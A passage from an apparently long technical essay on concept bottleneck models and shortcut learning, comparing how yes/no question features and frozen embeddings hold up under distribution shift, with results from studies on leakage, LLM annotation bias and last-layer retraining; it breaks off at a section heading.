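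Inferring the tail from the body isn't necessarily a shortcut in the sense used so far, because the relation holds for every familiar species. It fails only for a bird with an unusual combination of body and tail, whereas a link between species and background can fail as soon as someone photographs the birds elsewhere. The locality tests show a vulnerability, but they don't measure how much a particular shift would reduce accuracy.

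Answerers that take a frozen embedding as input have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear classifiers for single concepts often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that correlate with the concept but are not necessary for it. KnoBo's answerers are classifiers of this type.

### A number in the corner

In *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models*, Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) used text to try to keep such evidence out. Their model, XCB, learns yes/no concepts that nobody names in advance. During training, a second network processes a description of each image, such as a radiologist's report, and a penalty pushes the two networks towards the same concepts. This should make it hard for the model to use a feature that no description mentions.

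To test this, they printed its class number in the upper left corner of every training image, but not on the test images. The opaque baseline was a fine-tuned image network. In the table, the ordinary scores come from training without the printed number.

| F1 | Opaque network, ordinary | XCB, ordinary | Gap, ordinary | Gap after training with the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 1.00 | 0.96 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
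| Birds | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.77 | 0.74 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

The gap changes sign on all three collections, but XCB's lead is small given that the shortcut completely gives away the label. The differences alone don't show whether both models largely ignored the number or both relied on it. Alukaev and colleagues estimated how much each pixel contributed to the prediction for one image of a shape, and found that the opaque network depended mainly on the number and XCB more on the shape. The penalty is only a soft constraint, so a concept can still encode the number if this improves the training predictions enough. Testing without the number is also milder than testing with a wrong one.

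Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, present BEE, a method for finding shortcuts in the weights of ordinary classifiers. They remark in their introduction that concept bottleneck models don't address shortcuts learned in the bottleneck layer itself. They don't test this, but the locality results support it. A bottleneck model is readable only from the answers onwards, so a person can see that "black wing" counted towards "cuckoo", but not that a forest path produced that answer.

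### Leakage

An answer can be correct and still encode a shortcut. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a photograph shows a man and has "young" as one of its concepts. The model can improve its predictions by encoding a basketball team's name in the score for "young". Suppose young people get a score of 0.93 when the team's name is visible and 0.91 when it isn't (invented values). Both scores round to a correct yes, so the concept accuracy is 100%, but a readout with a large enough weight can use the 0.02 difference.

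Concept accuracy can't detect this, so *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* describes another measurement. It ranks the concepts from weakest to strongest correlation between their true values and the label. It then trains one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the scores predict the label much better than the true values do, they must contain something besides the concepts. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead swaps answerers and readouts between models. A large drop in accuracy suggests that each readout depended on quirks in its own answerer's scores.

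Leakage occurs when the score also contains a second fact that is not part of the question, as in the basketball example. The tail example shows a failure of locality instead, because the answerer uses the wrong part of the input to judge the right fact.

### When correcting the answers doesn't help

Some models leak by design. A standard bottleneck given only a random quarter of the bird attributes identifies 56.5% of the birds, while a fine-tuned opaque network identifies 71.4%. A *concept embedding model* (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The vector can hold information that the attributes miss, and accuracy rises to 74.4%. Hybrid models add opaque dimensions to the bottleneck, and residual models add a second predictor beside it. PCBM-h, which was as fragile as the linear probe on the reversed X-rays, is a residual model.

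These figures come from *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), which studies what happens when a person corrects the concepts on out-of-distribution inputs. Corrections should be especially useful there because a person may still understand an input that confuses the model, as when a radiologist reads a noisy scan. The team added random black and white pixels to test images and replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones.

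Correcting every concept made the standard bottleneck as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. A correction sets the score to exactly 1 or 0, which erases any other information in it. In a CEM, a correction only selects the "yes" or "no" vector, and the network computes both from the noisy image. The leaked information therefore remains, and the noise has made it misleading. Even with every concept correct, the CEM was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this problem *leakage poisoning*, and found that corrections did not reliably help the hybrid and residual models either.

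Their remedy, MixCEM, builds each concept vector from a fixed part and a part computed from the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) · image part

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is its entropy, which is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when p = 0.5. The image part keeps 92% of its strength at p = 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and 12% at 0.7. During training, the method also drops image parts at random, so the readout learns to work without them.

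On animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts available, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate than the CEM on noisy images after an expert corrected concepts. But most of the benefit depends on those corrections. Without them, and with noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7% of the birds and the CEM 24.1%, although both reach about 74.5% on clean images. Even with corrections, MixCEM didn't always return to its in-distribution accuracy when the concept list was incomplete. It may also fail when the image is so degraded that the expert can't judge the concept either.

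Noise tends to make the answers uncertain, and MixCEM uses this uncertainty as a warning sign. But when the background changes, a network that relies on the scene can be confidently wrong. On TravelingBirds with an incomplete concept list, MixCEM still beat IntCEM, a CEM variant designed for corrections, by more than 10 points after all corrections. With the full list and no corrections, another bottleneck, ProbCBM, did better than MixCEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the fixed concept vectors used in both ProbCBM and MixCEM help because they block information unrelated to the concepts.

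### Correct answers, wrong weights

Supplying true answers can also show which part of a model is at fault. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues did this with coloured digits in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). The model predicts whether a digit is odd or even, and its concepts are the digit and its colour. All odd digits are green in the training data, but in the test data all even digits are green instead.

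Every model failed the reversed test, including the team's own causal bottleneck. When the team supplied the true digit, the causal bottleneck reached about 90% accuracy, the largest improvement of any model. Supplying the true colour made no difference to any model.

The causal bottleneck arranges its concepts in a graph and predicts each one only from its direct causes. An algorithm first finds links in the data, which here included one between colour and parity. A language model then removes the links it classifies as non-causal, including this one. The readout therefore couldn't use colour, but the image network still could, and it misclassified the digits. In the other models the link remained, so the misleading colour influenced the parity prediction even when the digit was correct.

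The earlier decomposition of the gap combined wrong answers and badly fitted weights into one term, but the coloured-digit experiment separates them. Most of the causal model's failure came from wrong answers, while the other models also used correct answers wrongly. The remaining 10% is somewhat surprising, because the digit fully determines whether it is odd. It may arise because unfamiliar colours also disturb the readout's weights, which another network computes from the image. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that their image representations can fail on OOD data.

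This was also an easy case for the language model, since colour obviously doesn't make a number odd. In the X-ray test where age was the shortcut, the link between age and disease would be much harder to reject, because age does affect many diseases. A correct causal graph might keep that link, and the readout would still fail when the pairing reversed. Choosing the questions on confounded data, as LaBo did, can also bring a shortcut into the readout.

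### Language models as answerers

A language model that never trains on the task's labels can still make errors that depend on an irrelevant property of a text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which have no particular direction, from systematic ones, such as worse performance on certain linguistic styles.

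Even systematic errors can be harmless to a readout if they affect all inputs equally. They cause more trouble when they line up with the label. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a simple case. Let Z be 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and suppose a language model's ratings are too high by δ/2 when Z = 1 and too low by δ/2 when Z = 0. The errors ε average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups changes by

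Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z) = (δ/4) / (1/4) = δ

If errors in the answers to a question correlate with the label, the answers can seem to predict the label even when the question is unrelated to it. A readout will use that question, and will lose accuracy when the source of the errors no longer correlates with the label.

Dialect provides the clearest evidence. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 language models on pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), using yes/no questions about each text.

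| Property in the question | Change in the share of yes answers for AAVE | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −0.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

The experiment used only 15 introductions and 20 messages, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for other texts. "Professional tone" is arguably partly a matter of social convention, although Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for the penalty. The differences in the anger and toxicity answers are harder to defend, because the content was identical. In a separate experiment that changed only a first name, the average shifts were much smaller. For example, Black names lowered the share of yes answers about self-discipline by 0.06.

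Unusual spelling doesn't seem to explain such results. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared dialect with standard German in which each word had a 50% chance of being randomly altered. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed a stronger bias against the dialect than against the altered text.

These errors can line up with toxicity labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews older evidence, including a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used data sets. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of the texts labelled toxic are in AAVE, but only 20% of the others. With Törnberg's averages, dialect alone would make the answer "yes, the tone is professional" 0.774 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 31 percentage points less common among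 the toxic texts, and a "yes" on anger 6 points more common. The tone question would work partly as a dialect detector, and its errors would raise ID accuracy. This advantage would disappear on a forum where both classes have the same share of AAVE.

The evidence on other writing styles is less uniform. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) reports that all but one of its medical annotation models gave significantly different answers for at least two styles of patient message, but the directions conflicted. When messages lacked details, Olmo recommended a visit more often, while Qwen recommended one less often. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) similarly finds that some models err towards leniency and others towards neutrality, so changing models halfway through a project can reverse its conclusion. A readout fitted to one model's answers may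 therefore fail on another's, even if the texts stay the same.

Formatting also affects a language model's judgments, at least when it compares two answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models preferred the version with markdown formatting in 73–97% of pairs, while two people preferred it in 57% of a small subsample. If the better answers in the training data also have more formatting, this error is correlated with the label. The effect of length is harder to isolate, because making an answer longer means adding text, and a judge may be reacting to the quality of that text.

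### Wording and neighbouring questions

Changing the question can affect answers as much as changing the text. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings of the same question, while replacing words with synonyms shifted them by about 3. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes models that answer yes both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it.

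The format of the checks sometimes has little effect. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), 96–98% of correct reports passed six hand-written checks, whether the checks appeared as a yes/no list, as one paragraph or with a five-point scale for each. At most 4% passed a checklist with different, generated content.

Errors caused by a question's wording usually don't correlate with the label, because every input gets the same question. If a phrasing makes "yes" more likely for every input, the readout can adjust to it during training. Wording causes problems when someone changes it after training, or when a phrasing affects some kinds of text differently from others.

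Answers can also influence one another. A *halo effect* occurs when an overall impression affects the ratings of separate properties. If that impression correlates with the label, every rating partly reflects it, which has much the same effect as leakage. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly the ratings of different essay traits still correlate after accounting for quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 across 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. However, this measure depends heavily on the statistical set-up. The same human raters had values from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

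*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore judges one criterion at a time in its main experiments. This takes more model calls, but it at least prevents one question from changing the answer to another.

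### A test that counts flipped answers

Törnberg's pairs suggest a test that anyone with a suspected shortcut can run. Take n inputs x, make a copy x′ of each that differs only in the shortcut, and let the answerer process both. For question j, with answers aⱼ of 0 or 1, calculate

flip rate = (1/n) Σ |aⱼ(x′) − aⱼ(x)|

net shift = (1/n) Σ (aⱼ(x′) − aⱼ(x))

Suppose a researcher rewrites 200 reviews in another dialect, and the answers to one question change from no to yes in 30 cases and from yes to no in 10. The flip rate is 20%, and the net shift is +10 points. A neutral edit of similar size, such as the random noise in the German study, shows how many answers flip for other reasons. If 8% flip after the neutral edit, the dialect accounts for roughly the remaining 12 points of the flip rate.

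The next step is to run the trained readouts on the same pairs and count how many predicted labels change, once with the question answers and once with the embedding. If 12 of the 200 labels change with the questions and 34 with the embedding, the question-based readout is less sensitive to this shortcut but still affected by it. Comparing labels is useful because a change of 0.1 in an embedding has no obvious equivalent in yes/no answers. Both readouts need the same training data, and the embedding should be frozen, not fine-tuned.

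The pattern of flips also helps to locate the fault:

| What happens after the edit | Likely route |
|---|---|
| An answer flips although the true answer is the same | The answerer uses the shortcut |
| Rounded answers stay the same, but the prediction from graded scores flips | Leakage |
| Only the answer to a question about the shortcut flips, correctly, and so does the prediction | The readout uses the shortcut |

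Someone has to check that the edit leaves the true answers unchanged. A star symbol added to a review, for example, might reasonably count as evidence that the reviewer recommends the product.

Some shortcuts, such as a patient's age in an X-ray, also can't be edited without changing other parts of the image. A researcher can instead compare the model's answers with a radiologist's in each age group, among patients with the same true answer. If the error rate changes with age, the model may be using age as evidence, or it may just be worse at reading some of the images.

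## When do question features lose more than embeddings?

When a shortcut in X-ray images reversed, KnoBo's question features lost far less accuracy than a linear probe. In a similar test with bird photographs, question features lost more. Question features may lose accuracy because the answerer misreads degraded inputs or unfamiliar combinations of properties, because the question set omits something that matters in the new data, or because correct answers no longer relate to the label in the same way.

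### Five shifts with the same embedding

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, a paper published at the ICLR 2025 conference, compared concept bottlenecks with a linear probe on the same frozen embedding. The embedding comes from versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Each bottleneck has the form

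prediction = W·C·φ(x) + b

where φ(x) is the embedding of image x, each row of C is a direction in the embedding that stands for one concept, and W and b belong to the readout. PCBM, which is PCBM-h without its opaque second predictor, finds each direction by separating example images that show the concept from images that don't. A label-free bottleneck uses concepts proposed by GPT-3 instead. The team also tested a *zero-shot* classifier, which uses no training labels and picks the class whose name best matches the image.

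CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and their test images have 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. In Waterbirds, the training images show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the test images swap the backgrounds. In Metashift, the training images show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test images all show shelves. The Camelyon17 tissue images come from three hospitals for training and a different one for testing.

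| Accuracy (%), familiar → new data | Zero-shot | Linear probe | PCBM | Label-free | Gap, PCBM | Gap, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, corrupted | 91.2 → 66.7 | 93.3 → 84.1 | 92.6 → 82.6 | 95.2 → 81.2 | +0.7 → +1.5 | −2.0 → +2.9 |
| CIFAR100, corrupted | 62.7 → 51.9 | 66.7 → 55.3 | 66.0 → 51.5 | 68.4 → 52.2 | +0.7 → +3.8 | −1.7 → +3.1 |
| Waterbirds | 82.6 → 61.1 | 97.4 → 54.1 | 97.8 → 32.0 | 98.8 → 46.2 | −0.4 → +22.1 | −1.4 → +7.9 |
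| Metashift | 95.7 → 94.7 | 97.3 → 80.4 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 98.0 → 83.7 | −0.7 → −4.1 | −0.8 → −3.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 77.7 → 84.6 | 92.1 → 93.7 | 89.1 → 89.7 | 94.2 → 91.8 | +3.1 → +4.0 | −2.1 → +1.9 |

(The gaps are measured against the linear probe.)

The label-free bottleneck beats the probe on all five familiar data sets but loses to it on four of the five new ones. Metashift is the only new data set where neither bottleneck loses to the probe. Even there, the zero-shot classifier beats both bottlenecks by about 10 points, probably because it was never trained on labels that correlated with the furniture in the images.

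The smaller changes should be treated with some caution. A bottleneck of this form is a linear probe with the weights W·C, so a well-trained probe should do at least about as well on familiar data. Yet a third bottleneck, whose concepts are learned directions without names, scores 83.9% on CIFAR100, 17 points above the probe. With 50,000 training images, a lead that large suggests that the probe could have been trained better. The label-free score on corrupted CIFAR10 also has a standard error of 2.8 points. On Camelyon17, the result depends on the embedding. With MedCLIP, a network meant for chest X-rays, PCBM's gap shrinks from +3.0 to +1.0 instead of growing. The 22-point increase on Waterbirds is too large for these problems to explain.

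### Degraded inputs

Corrupting an image changes its embedding but not the true answers to questions about it, since a blurred frog is still green. The concept directions come from clean images, so this change can shift the scores. These tests use mild corruption, the second of five levels, because stronger corruption damaged the embedding too much for the team's remedy to work.

How far wrong answers reduce accuracy depends on the readout. In the brain-prediction study, single errors mattered little because each prediction drew on many answers. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues include a task at the other extreme, in which a model checks Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block is correct, and a board is valid only if all 27 are. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the model rejects a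 valid board with probability

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷

This is 24% for ε = 1% and 75% for ε = 5%, so a small decline in answer quality can ruin a prediction that depends on every answer.

CONDA, the method that Choi and colleagues propose, adapts a bottleneck to new images without their true labels. It uses provisional labels from the zero-shot classifier or the linear probe, whichever is more confident about the image. The adaptation has three steps:

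1. *Concept-score alignment* adjusts the concept directions so that the new images' scores resemble those of the same class in training.
2. *Linear-probing adaptation* refits the readout to the provisional labels.
3. A *residual concept bottleneck* adds a few new directions, usually five, with a penalty for overlapping with the existing ones.

The first step minimises

log(D_own / D_other) + λ·‖C − C₀‖²

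where D_own is the distance between an image's scores and the training scores of its provisional class, D_other is the average distance to the other classes, and C₀ contains the original directions. The second term keeps a direction for "stripes" from drifting too far from stripes.

Which step helps most depends on the shift. On corrupted images and at the new hospital, alignment alone does better than all three steps together, which suggests that errors in the answers caused the loss. On Waterbirds and Metashift, alignment does almost nothing, while refitting the readout alone recovers about as much as all three steps, or more. Where figures are reported, adding new concepts to the other two steps gains only 0.6 points on Metashift and 0.4 on three kinds of noise in CIFAR10.

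With all three steps, PCBM rises from 32.0% to 60.7% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 93.7% on Metashift. Both scores are within a point of the zero-shot classifier's because the bottleneck was trained on labels that the classifier helped to produce. On the other three data sets, PCBM gains between 1 and 3 points.

The adaptation method lowers accuracy when its provisional labels are bad. On Metashift images with the highest level of noise, its first two steps lowered PCBM's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%. Before adaptation, PCBM was 5.5 points ahead of the linear probe on these images, so degraded inputs don't always hurt question features more than embeddings.

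### Unfamiliar combinations

An answerer can also fail on a clear image if the combination of properties is new. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with synthetic bird pictures with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown often draws an ordinary blue jay. The team therefore generated two images from the same random noise, one of a blue jay and one of a species that naturally has a yellow crown. At each early step, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two images wherever these were similar. After those steps, they let the images develop separately. A vision-language model filtered the results, and people checked samples of what remained. The final set has 38,400 images covering 768 combinations of species and attribute.

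The models were trained on real photographs of birds. The table shows how often each model predicts the visible new attribute and how often it predicts the old attribute, which is typical of the species but no longer present.

| Share of answers (%) | Correct on ordinary photographs | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 95.9 | 40.8 | 48.4 |
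| Joint bottleneck | 96.1 | 34.3 | 46.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 77.9 | 45.7 | 12.8 |
| One network per concept | 78.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| People | 79.4 | 94.0 | 3.2 |

The two standard bottlenecks predict the missing attribute more often than the visible one. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer attributes from the species they recognise. They also note that every bottleneck detects the new attribute less often than chance. That comparison is less informative than it seems, because the correct answer is always yes, so a model that rarely predicts yes will score low. The network trained separately for each concept, for example, almost always predicts no.

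CLIP and similar models had an easier task, choosing one attribute or none from a group such as all the crown colours. They picked the new attribute in 39–47% of images and the old one in 18–27%, compared with about 9% by chance. Large-scale pretraining therefore helps, but these models also tend to pick attributes typical of the species.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training labels. As on TravelingBirds, all photographs of a species share the same attribute labels, so recognising the species is enough to get every answer right. These labels agree with what an annotator saw in the individual photograph only about 82% of the time, which is why people score so low on ordinary photographs in the table. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the annotators' answers for each photograph.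 The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while common concept bottleneck models reach over 70%. The annotations are noisy, with one worker per image, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit. But when they forced a network to judge each concept from a small patch of the image, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, much closer to the 37.5% achieved with the annotations.

*SUB* tests a bottleneck's answers but not its species predictions, and it has no embedding readout for comparison, so it doesn't show how the performance gap changes. A bottleneck that gives the yellow-crowned blue jay all the usual attributes of a blue jay will probably still predict the species correctly. Wrong answers lower accuracy when the label depends on the attribute itself, as it would if the task were to detect disease and a yellow crown were a sign of it.

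### Missing questions

A question set chosen on one source can lack questions that would be useful on another. Suppose a team generates and prunes questions on kitchenware reviews and then applies the model to film reviews. The team would be unlikely to propose "Is the plot predictable?", and pruning would remove it anyway because the answer is no for every kitchenware review. An embedding of a film review still encodes a complaint about the plot. The readout was not trained on such complaints, but the embedding may place them near other expressions of boredom or disappointment that the readout weights negatively.

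On Waterbirds, for example, PCBM used concepts from a general collection of nature scenes, colours and textures, none of which concerned birds. In training, its readout learned to predict land birds from land concepts and water birds from water concepts. It had little else to use, so its accuracy fell well below chance (50%) when the backgrounds switched. The probe had access to features of the birds in the same embedding and scored 54.1%, which is no better than guessing but 22 points higher than PCBM. KnoBo's questions, by contrast, were mostly about signs of disease, which helps explain why they did better than embeddings under the same kind of reversal.

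CONDA's third step added five new directions, which supplied some of what was missing. An automatic labelling method described three of them as feathers, wings and beak. But the readout had also begun to use land concepts as evidence for water birds, which fits the new images and would fail again if the backgrounds switched back.

A fixed concept list does not always perform much worse on new classes. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) trains a model to describe embeddings as combinations of named concepts, using only some of the classes in a data set. On the remaining classes, the model performs almost as well as a version trained on all the classes, even though the classes were chosen to share few concepts. However, both versions are concept models, so the experiment measures only the effect of not training on the new classes, not what the concepts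 miss compared with the raw embedding.

Skirzyński and colleagues offer a more controlled way to study omissions. They generate pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts according to a known rule. A researcher can leave a relevant feature, such as foot shape, out of the concept list, or leave one kind of foot out of the training images. Because the rule is known, the researcher can measure the loss from a missing question separately from the loss due to wrong answers.

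### Correct answers that no longer mean the same

Question features can fail even when the list of questions is complete and every answer is correct. Suppose a shop trains a model to recognise positive reviews of cast-iron pans, then uses it on laptop reviews. As in the earlier review example, the answer to "Does the reviewer recommend the product?" matches the label 75% of the time. The answer to "Does the reviewer call the product heavy?" is yes in 80% of positive pan reviews and 20% of negative ones. For laptops, these percentages are reversed. Half of all reviews are positive, and the two answers are independent given the label.

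For pan reviews, the second question is more predictive, so the readout uses the second answer whenever the two answers differ. As a result, it gets 80% of pan reviews and 20% of laptop reviews right. Every question was answered correctly, so a more accurate answerer would not improve these results.

The embedding also contains the tone of the writing, which is right 80% of the time for both products. The embedding's readout again works like a majority vote, with an accuracy of 0.60 + 0.35s, where s is now the fraction of the time that "heavy means good" is right.

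| Accuracy | Pans | Laptops | Laptops, after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 88% | 67% | 88% |
| Questions | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Gap | +8 | +47 | +8 |

The embedding loses less because it has an additional stable signal to counter the misleading one. If it contained only the same two signals as the questions, both models would fall to 20% and the gap would stay at zero. A changed relation therefore doesn't favour either kind of feature by itself, but a short question set has fewer stable signals to counter it. Some credibility signals in the misinformation study also stopped being informative when the subject changed.

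*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a similar failure with real photographs. The training pictures of beds contained cats, and the test pictures contained dogs. A sparse linear bottleneck had learned to use "cat" as evidence for "bed". When the researchers set the cat concept to zero, its accuracy on beds fell to 0%, compared with 82% for a non-linear bottleneck. They did not refit the weights after removing the concept, so the 0% shows how much the linear readout relied on cats, but not that its other concepts were useless. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra retrain after removing undesirable concepts and report better accuracy for the worst-performing group on Waterbirds, Metashift and two other data sets.

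*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests linear probes that predict from a language model's hidden states whether its output is correct. The probes perform worse on new tasks, especially those with long outputs, but probes trained and tested on the same task still work well. The information is still in the hidden states, but its relation to correctness appears to differ between tasks.

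### Three signs that separate the causes

Three measurements on a labelled sample of the new data can help distinguish these causes: how often the answers are correct, how accurate the existing readout is when a person supplies the true answers, and how much accuracy improves after refitting the readout.

| Cause | Answer accuracy on new data | With true answers | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
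| Degraded inputs | falls | usually recovers | recovers if the errors are consistent |
| Unfamiliar combinations | falls mainly on those combinations | recovers if the readout learned from genuine answers | may recover partly |
| Missing questions | stays high | hardly changes | stays below a refitted embedding |
| Changed relation to the label | stays high | hardly changes | recovers |

Answer accuracy is meaningful only if the question keeps the same definition. Three kilograms is heavy for a laptop but ordinary for an iron pan, so the definition of "Is it heavy?" can change with the object. For answerers trained on separate data, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explicitly allows the inputs to differ between the two data sets but assumes that the same input always has the same true answer. The answers also need checking on each kind of input, because average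 accuracy can hide failures on rare combinations.

Supplying true answers can make predictions worse if the readout learned from scores that tracked something else. For example, if the score for "yellow crown" tracked the species in training, the readout learned to use it as evidence of the species, and a correct answer about an unusual bird may push the prediction the wrong way. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that in models with leakage, corrections may also fail to restore accuracy because other misleading information remains.

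Refitting needs the most care. When Choi and colleagues adapted PCBM using the true labels of the test images, its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR100 rose to 97.3%, above the 66.0% it had reached on clean images. Because the model was scored on the same images it had adapted to, this isn't evidence that refitting would help on further images. A proper test would refit the model on one part of the new data and score it on another. The embedding's readout should be refitted on the same examples, preferably with several sample sizes, because a small sample favours the representation with fewer weights.

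A successful refit can also hide the fact that questions are missing. On Waterbirds, a readout with only background concepts can do very well on the new images by reversing its weights, so the problem looks like a changed relation between answers and label. Reversing the weights doesn't help if the readout is refit on images where each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. If the questions cover only the background, accuracy should then stay near 50%, while a probe that can use features of the birds should do better.

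## Can an embedding be made robust without giving up its information?

Most of the embeddings that lost to question features in the reversed tests had readouts fitted to data in which the shortcut was always or nearly always right. A researcher who suspects a shortcut can refit the readout on balanced data. In the review example, this changes the gap with a reversed star from −11.5 to +5 points, but loses 11.5 points on familiar data. A fair comparison with question features therefore requires treating the embedding's shortcuts first, which can be done in several ways.

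### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned the refit into a remedy called deep feature reweighting (DFR). They first fine-tune a network on all the training data, which contains the shortcut. They then discard the final linear layer, freeze the rest of the network and fit a new final layer on a small data set in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. Balancing the data this way requires knowing the shortcut's value for each example. Because the embedding has many dimensions for so few examples, a penalty pushes unhelpful weights to zero. A linear probe on a general-purpose embedding needs only the second step.

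The method can work only if the stable signal is already in the embedding. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds, where 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that the model handles worst. It was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when the same birds were shown on plain grey. When no training image had a wrong background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network could recognise the birds even though its last layer relied heavily on the background. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, probably helped.

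The main results cover two image datasets and two text datasets. In CelebA, the label is blond hair and the shortcut is the person's sex. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction between two sentences. In CivilComments, mentions of a demographic group are correlated with toxicity.

| Accuracy (%) | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
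|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they are close to in-distribution (ID) scores. They fall by 1 to 5 points.

### Where retraining falls short

Some later versions of the method seemed to work without balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training data and for the data used to refit the last layer. Refitting tended to beat ordinary training only when the refitting data was better balanced than the training data.

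The versions without shortcut labels balance the data indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.30 counts about 13 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Examples that contradict the shortcut tend to have a low p, so they gain influence even though nobody has identified the shortcut. But mislabelled and difficult examples gain influence too, and the method needs some training examples that contradict the shortcut. KnoBo's tests had none, because the shortcut predicted the correct label for every training image.

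The embedding can also make the signals hard to separate. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) used pictures that combine a photograph of an object, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit, which is the shortcut. They replaced first the photograph and then the digit with one from another example, and compared how much the model's output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change in an ordinary network, 81.6% after DFR and 95.6% in a network trained on data without the shortcut.

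Chew and Wang blame a step called pooling, which averages each feature over the whole picture, so that one number mixes the digit and the object. A linear readout can still recover the object if the embedding contains suitable mixtures. For example, if one dimension holds object + digit and another holds object − digit, adding the two cancels the digit. But a small balanced set may not be enough to find the right weights. When Chew and Wang replaced pooling with a trainable step that can give more weight to some parts of the picture, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%. Accuracy on the minority groups improved less, from 75.6% with DFR to 79.0%. The same limit applies to a question answerer that reads a pooled embedding, because it has to work with the same mixed numbers.

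Their Waterbirds result also suggests that much of the original success came from pretraining. With a network trained from scratch, DFR raised minority-group accuracy only from 67.4% to 73.3%.

A higher worst-group score can also come from a change in the model's cut-off. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions, some with a patch beside the lesion. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Neither group contains the patch, so the new readout may just classify more patchless lesions as malignant.

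### Erasing a named confounder

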